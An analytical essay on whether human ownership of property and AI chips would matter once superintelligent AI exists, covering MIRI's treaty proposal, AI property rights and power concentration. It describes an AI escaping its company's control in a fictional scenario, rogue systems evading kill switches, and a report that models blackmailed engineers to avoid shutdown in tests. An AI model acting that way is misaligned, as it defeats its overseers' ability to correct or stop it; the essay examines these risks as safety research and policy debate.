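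Filan also asked why, if fear of setting a bad example is so powerful, humans kill pigs without worrying that AIs will treat humans the same way. Assadi said pigs don't observe any rule against killing. He added that most people have never thought about how future AIs might treat them, whereas AIs will know that newer AIs are coming. He conceded that the argument might be a reason for him to become a vegetarian again.

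Owners could still lose their property even if nearly every AI respects it. Filan suggested that each AI might have a 0.5% chance of expropriating somebody, and that once one had started, others would have less reason to hold back. With 500 AIs deciding independently, the chance that at least one would try is about 92%. Assadi found the possibility somewhat concerning but thought AIs might police each other. He put the risk of human extinction or something comparable at 5 to 10% even if governments followed his advice, and perhaps twice that if they didn't.

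AIs may also stop fearing that they would be next. In the discussion of the sunlight essay, another reader argued that AIs would eventually be able to foresee every remaining shock to their economy. They could then work out whether robbing humans would cause them trouble later, and go ahead if it wouldn't. A participant in the discussion of *The Problem* pointed out that AIs much smarter than people could also take everything legally, through lobbying, advertising and small print.

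### Expropriations that spread and expropriations that stopped

Assadi cites several conquerors who left property alone. The Spanish made members of the Aztec royal family into nobles, and some Indian royal houses kept lands until 1948, after British rule had ended. The Mongols are said to have considered killing the Chinese and turning the country into pasture, until an adviser persuaded them to tax it instead. But these conquerors needed people to grow food, pay taxes and run local government. The cases are good evidence that productive subjects often keep something, but not that owners who produce nothing would.

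The safety of idle owners depends mainly on whether robbing one group makes the robbers' own property less secure. The Bolsheviks took from both factory owners and the peasants who fed the cities, so producers of almost every kind had reason to stop producing. American settlers and their government took the Cherokees' land even though the Cherokees had adopted modern farming under an earlier agreement. Assadi argues that this was a mistake, because other tribes learned not to trust the United States and the wars against them became more costly. That may be right, but white Americans did not start to worry about their own property. Neither did the British colonists in Tasmania, where settlers killed many of the inhabitants and the authorities removed the survivors to a penal colony. Assadi calls Tasmania the most plausible case of a total expropriation that benefited those who carried it out.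 He notes that the gap in technology was enormous, and that the two peoples had never shared a legal system, whereas humans and AIs would.

German Jews, however, had shared a legal system with their neighbours for generations. The Nazi state took their property by decree, while most other Germans kept theirs. Assadi cites the pastor Martin Niemöller, who at first supported Hitler and turned against the regime when it began to target Christians of Jewish ancestry. The persecution did spread, but largely within categories the regime had defined, and it did not end property rights in general. Assadi attributes such crimes to irrational ideology, which can explain why the regime stole but not why property rights survived among everyone else.

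These are only a few cases, all involving humans, but they suggest that expropriation unsettles the people who carry it out when the victims are producers or when nobody can tell where it will stop. Grace reached a similar conclusion by reasoning about incentives. She warned that an obvious dividing line would make it easier for a majority to gather on one side, and would make a robbery look like a special case that needn't happen again.

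Assadi's case therefore depends on the line between humans and AIs being blurred, while MIRI's depends on it being sharp. The reader who defended the legal argument expected the line to blur, because smarter models cost more to run and many future AIs would be no cleverer than people. Conflict might then be between workers and property owners instead, which would still put at risk anyone whose only place in the economy came from owning chips.

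Humans currently own the AIs and the AIs own nothing, so the line between the two is about as sharp as it could be. Hanson's *Seek Peace, Not Values* recommended mixing humans and robots and using the same institutions for both. Assadi wants to give AIs wages and property once they have stable goals, which he thought the models of early 2026 lacked. People could keep owning land, shares and compute companies, but they would no longer own the AIs. A company that wanted this protection for its data centre would have to give up its legal right to direct the AI inside it.

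### Would the owners use the switch?

Yudkowsky and Soares think possessing the chips wouldn't protect a company either, even though its staff could try to cut the power to a dangerous AI without relying on courts or other AIs. The sixth chapter of their book is called "We'd Lose", and its companion page, *Resources for Chapter 6*, describes trying to counter, contain or keep up with superintelligent AIs as "a dicey affair". The chapter also addresses the objection that an AI is harmless while it is stuck inside a computer.

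Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the danger with a story about a company called Galvanic and its AI, Sable. Galvanic sees warning signs and keeps going. In *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?*, a page of the online supplement, they call this decision "in a sense, the point of no return". Sable escapes, and from then on Galvanic's control of its own chips makes no difference. The story ends in human extinction, so Galvanic loses the chips too. Yudkowsky and Soares say they deliberately kept Sable relatively unintelligent for as long as possible.

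The story is coherent, but that doesn't make it likely. Its first half is easy to believe. A company that switches off its best model bears the loss itself, while the danger falls on everyone and its competitors carry on. Warning signs are also ambiguous, especially if the AI is trying to look safe. The second half depends on the AI being able to run elsewhere before anyone acts. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that there is already "no single plug to pull", because very capable systems run across many machines. Companies can turn off individual servers, and they are experimenting with ways to detect and stop rogue agents. Researchers don't yet know whether these methods would work against a system designed to evade them.

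Possession, unlike legal title, would let the company threaten to wreck its chips, as the weaker AIs could in Assadi's example. If the superintelligence believed the threat, it would gain little by attacking, and even a small benefit from trade might be enough to prevent an attack. But the threat would work only if the superintelligence needed those particular chips, and if the staff noticed an attack in time and were willing to destroy the most valuable thing the company owned. The staff are much more likely to manage this before the AI can run anywhere else.

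## When does control of compute matter, and does alignment come before distribution?

Switching off one data centre in time would not stop another company from building the same AI a few months later. MIRI therefore wants governments to act earlier, while building a superintelligence still takes thousands of specialised chips that inspectors can find and count. Control of compute matters a great deal at that stage. MIRI also thinks it would matter who directed a superintelligence if somebody had learned how to align one. Its claim that ownership is worthless concerns a superintelligence built before anyone knows how to align one.

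### Chips as something a treaty can limit

Yudkowsky and Soares want to make it illegal for individuals to own more than "(say) eight" unmonitored H100s, a type of Nvidia chip that AI companies use in large numbers. They admit in *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, a page of the book's online supplement, that something would be lost. But few people would notice the limit, because nine H100s cost at least $270,000, and Yudkowsky and Soares think that setting it too high could kill everyone. The figure of eight is approximate. In the draft treaty on the book's website, *Article V Chip Consolidation* sets the limit at the equivalent of 16 H100s, and the notes to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* describe many of its numbers as guesses.

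In November 2025, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a fuller proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). It describes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would limit the computation used to train an AI, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic. The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval, and inspectors would monitor them. Nobody could keep chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000, together outside a monitored site. People could go on using existing models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴.

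MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that developers can estimate FLOP before they train an AI, but can measure its capabilities only afterward, when it may be too late. Sixteen H100s would need 730 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, and inspectors might well notice a run that long. At the same speed, the chips would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week, so a group with a legal number of unmonitored chips could easily do a run that required approval. MIRI concedes that inspectors probably couldn't monitor such small clusters reliably, and that nobody knows how many FLOP a superintelligence requires. It describes its thresholds as a gamble.

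Better algorithms would weaken the limits further. Scher and colleagues report that the computation needed to reach a given capability has fallen about threefold each year. If that continued, the number of chips inspectors allowed would have to fall just as fast, from 16 to less than one within three years. A December 2025 analysis by MIRI suggests that the computation needed to match existing models might fall 60-fold a year, which would bring the limit below one chip in the first year. The proposal therefore also bans some AI research, though its authors dislike the idea. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research.

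Under the agreement, a company could still legally own its chips but would have to let inspectors into the building and could no longer train whatever it liked. Governments would take over much of the power that compute now gives its owners. A single owner who chose not to build would achieve much less. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but didn't enforce the ban elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

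MIRI's plan assumes that existing models aren't yet dangerous enough to require controls on running them as well as on training new ones. MIRI made that judgment in 2025, before the hacking incidents of 2026, and may already need to revise it. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a rival plan that would stretch development over perhaps a decade instead of halting it. Companies in several countries would move towards superintelligence under a verified deal between the major powers. Its proponents argue that going slower would reduce both the risk of losing control of AI and the risk of concentrated power. The companies that owned the chips would keep more influence under this plan than under MIRI's.

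### Whom would an aligned superintelligence serve?

Power concentration here means that a few people use AI to gain lasting control over everyone else. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, treats it as a separate worry from extinction. In Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), he says that anyone who could steer a superintelligence would probably have a decisive advantage over everyone else, like the one Europeans with guns had over people who had never seen one.

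Scher and colleagues cite this worry in response to the objection that tracking chips and researchers under their agreement would help authoritarian governments. Without an agreement, they write, a private company will probably build the first superintelligence, and if it is aligned, "perhaps 1-10 individuals" would control it. This response is most persuasive to readers who doubt the rest of MIRI's case, because if the company's AI would almost certainly be misaligned, those people would almost certainly not gain power through it, and the agreement would prevent less danger of dictatorship.

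In *A conversation on concentration of power* (2026), Joe Rogero of MIRI's communications team explains why he thinks such rulers are unlikely. The dialogue is about an AI that serves only Elon Musk, who tells it to make Mars habitable. If the AI follows his words literally, it may take the materials from Earth. If it tries to do what he means, it has to decide whether it can cut down California's redwoods to make room for factories, and what to do about people who object. Musk's answers might depend on how the AI phrased its questions, and he might give an order while drunk and regret it the next morning. The AI could also talk him into wanting whatever was easiest to provide. Rogero concludes that Musk would remain in charge only if the AI cared about what he would want on reflection. If the builders only came close to making it care about that, he thinks, Musk would most likely end up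 as a puppet or dead.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky proposed a goal of this kind, but for all of humanity. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and would act where those wishes agree. He proposed this partly to give people less reason to fight over who programs the AI. A superintelligence with this goal would not favour its owner, so shares in it might be worth little even after somebody had solved alignment. But builders who knew how to give an AI this goal could also choose a more selfish one.

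Rogero accepts this, and thinks that anyone who could aim an AI at humanity's considered wishes could probably aim it at one person's. Serving an ordinary person's wishes might not turn out too badly for others, since most people care about their family and friends, who care about others in turn, but serving a cruel person's would be a disaster. He considers this problem less urgent because good governance could probably solve it, and because he thinks most current paths end with the builder dying along with everyone else. One forum commenter suggests a less flattering reason for such priorities, which is that people worried about AI may talk mostly about a halt because it is easy to agree on, and avoid the question of whose wishes an AI should serve because it is divisive.

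Rogero's argument applies only to superintelligence. A reader replied that a lasting dictatorship needs mass surveillance, automated weapons and loyal security forces, and that much weaker AI could provide all of these. Rogero agrees that AI already makes this danger worse. A small group could therefore take power using AIs too weak to overthrow them, and could then decide whether to build a superintelligence.

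Ownership already affects the decision whether to build a superintelligence, because whoever controls an AI company's board can decide whether the company trains a more powerful model, waits or lobbies for a treaty. In MIRI's view, voting shares help determine who can make that decision, but they don't affect who rules once a misaligned superintelligence exists.

### Can developers set an AI's goals yet?

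Evidence from current models is mixed. In earlier experiments with fictional dilemmas, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of training older versions of Anthropic's Claude to behave better. Training on cases that resembled the test improved a model's score on that test, but not its behaviour in separate audits. Training it to advise people facing ethical dilemmas worked better, and reduced its own misconduct on the test almost to zero. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories about AIs that behave well, also helped.

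The poor results from training on similar cases fit the book's slogan that you don't get what you train for. The results from training on advice count somewhat against it, because the good behaviour carried over from giving advice to facing a dilemma, which is quite a different task. But Anthropic could switch these models off and retrain them at any point. Nobody can safely test how an AI behaves when it really could take over and knows it, so even excellent results would leave open the case that matters most to MIRI. Bad results are inconclusive too, because a model that cheats shows only that its developers' present methods are unreliable, and later methods might still work.

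*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from an internal Anthropic document, describes most current models as pretty well aligned. Its author would find it a close call whether to trust the considered wishes of Claude 3 Opus or those of an average person. MIRI is more pessimistic. Its *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* quotes a 2023 OpenAI statement that current techniques depend on human supervision, and that humans won't be able to supervise AIs much smarter than themselves.

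AI might also do the alignment research itself. *Alignment is not solved* reports that Claude now writes almost all the research code and does much of the work of finding misaligned behaviour in other models. It also argues that if humans could work out how to align a superintelligence, an automated researcher of human ability could too. This would make compute far more valuable than MIRI allows, because a company with more chips could run more of these researchers and so gain the ability to direct its future superintelligence.

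Scher and colleagues grant that the plan might work if companies were much more careful than they are now, but they still call it an irresponsible gamble. The first AIs able to do the research might not solve the problem quickly, and more capable ones would be more dangerous to use. The company would also need automated researchers that were already aligned, or a way to get honest work out of ones that weren't. Current models do useful research, which makes the plan more credible than it was a few years ago. But extra chips would help only if the company could tell a good solution from one that merely looked good.

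### What if the AIs obey their owners?

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, are mainly worried about AIs that do what their owners want. They expect companies to stop hiring junior staff, then replace managers, and perhaps eventually run without any people. Governments of resource-rich countries often neglect their citizens because they don't depend on taxing citizens' work. Drago and Laine fear that AI will give every government and large company the same reason to neglect people.

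Laine had argued earlier that AI would make capital, including data centres, matter more than ever. Money is currently a poor substitute for talent. Jeff Bezos had $4.7 billion in 2000, when his rocket company Blue Origin started, but SpaceX started two years later with less money and achieved far more. If companies could copy an AI as good as the best engineer, anyone with enough chips could buy that talent. Laine doesn't expect people to starve. By his estimate, if the wealth of American billionaires doubled sixteen times, 1% of it would be enough to give everyone on Earth the equivalent of $500,000. He fears a comfortable society that never changes, because the people at the top no longer need anyone else's work and so aren't threatened by strikes.

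Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, told 80,000 Hours about a similar future. Voters elect whoever offers them the most money and are happy because they are getting rich, while a handful of people decide foreign policy and investment behind the scenes. Distributing the wealth would therefore not be enough to keep power from being concentrated in a few people.

Laine assumes that AIs will work for whoever pays for them, within the limits of their safety training. MIRI would accept this as a rough description of today's chatbots but not of a superintelligence. *The Intelligence Curse* first recommends protecting the world against catastrophes. It proposes doing so without centralising control, and spreading AI widely so that ordinary people keep some economic power. This conflicts with MIRI's plan to bring the chips together under inspection. Scher and colleagues reply to decentralised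 proposals of this kind that some AI-enabled weapons will probably be cheap to use and very hard to defend against. They also want fewer unmonitored chips, whoever owns them.

Even if MIRI is right that alignment has to come first, distribution may still be urgent, partly because it affects whether governments agree to a halt. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their proposed agreement doesn't yet exist. If people lose their jobs and bargaining power before that changes, they may find it harder to make governments restrain the companies that own the chips.

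Some defenders of property rights also put alignment first. A commenter on Lermen's essay about owning galaxies argued that money might survive, but granted that nobody would get anything if AI were misaligned. Another reader objected that this depended on how it was misaligned. The first commenter imagined a superintelligence that followed a published specification, as companies intend current models to do. A chief executive who wanted to turn it into a personal servant would have to get past the alignment team, the shareholders and the government. The existing economy could then carry on, and shareholders could grow enormously rich but would remain below the small committee that controlled the AIs.

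Other commenters doubted these safeguards. They said a chief executive could fill the important posts with loyal people, or change the specification through steps that each looked harmless. The company as a whole might also use the AI for its own benefit. These objections concern who writes the specification, whereas Yudkowsky doubts that a superintelligence would follow any specification. One commenter quotes his example of asking a powerful AI to copy a strawberry cell by cell without destroying the world as a side effect. The task raises no question about whose values the AI should serve, but he thinks nobody knows how to align an AI well enough for even that.

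In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) rejects putting alignment first. He argues that talk of superintelligence benefits the people gaining power now, because it presents the heads of AI companies as humanity's reluctant guardians and distracts from warehouse surveillance, job losses and automated weapons. He points out that a 2023 American executive order on AI mentioned labour and civil rights but placed its strongest obligations on very large models.

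Bourgon is not convinced that companies talk about extinction to attract investors. He says their leaders were worried before they ran companies, and that a business that wanted governments to leave it alone would be unlikely to advertise that its product might kill everyone. O'Sullivan's criticism fits those companies better than it fits MIRI, whose agreement would stop the companies' most valuable work. The criticism also concerns who benefits from the prediction, not whether it is true. But governments have limited time, and if superintelligence is a long way off, O'Sullivan is right that the attention it gets harms workers and people under surveillance.

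### Losing out without a takeover

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that human owners would probably lose most of their economic power even if AI developed slowly and everyone obeyed the law. He compares them to Europe's landed aristocrats, who entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and a great deal of political power. New fortunes came from factories and railways instead of farmland, and within one or two centuries the aristocrats had become a minor force, in many countries peacefully.

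Landowners could take nearly everything their tenants produced above subsistence because they knew roughly what each field would yield. They did not know what a factory on the same land might earn, so the factory owner kept much of the profit. Independent AIs would similarly understand new industries better than their human investors, so they could keep and reinvest part of what they earned.

Even small losses of this kind would add up. Suppose the original owners capture a fraction r of the new wealth in each round of growth, and each round creates far more wealth than existed before it. After n rounds, they hold about rⁿ of the total. If r is 0.99, their share halves after 69 rounds. Millidge thinks established owners today probably capture less than half of new wealth. If r is 0.5, their share falls below 0.1% after ten rounds. They could still be far richer than now, because the total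 would have grown so much, but they would own a shrinking part of the economy and understand less and less of what their own companies were doing.

Laine expects today's owners of capital to become almost impossible to displace, while Millidge expects newcomers to overtake them. Which prediction is more plausible depends largely on whether AIs can own things. If AIs remain tools that do what their owners want, the profits stay with those owners and Laine's prediction is more plausible, but Millidge's is more plausible if AIs can trade and save on their own account. Millidge therefore wants people to prevent AIs from supporting themselves independently and to keep long-term decisions in human hands. Assadi's proposal to let AIs earn wages and hold property might give them a reason to respect human property, but on Millidge's account it would also create the competitors that gradually overtake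 human owners.
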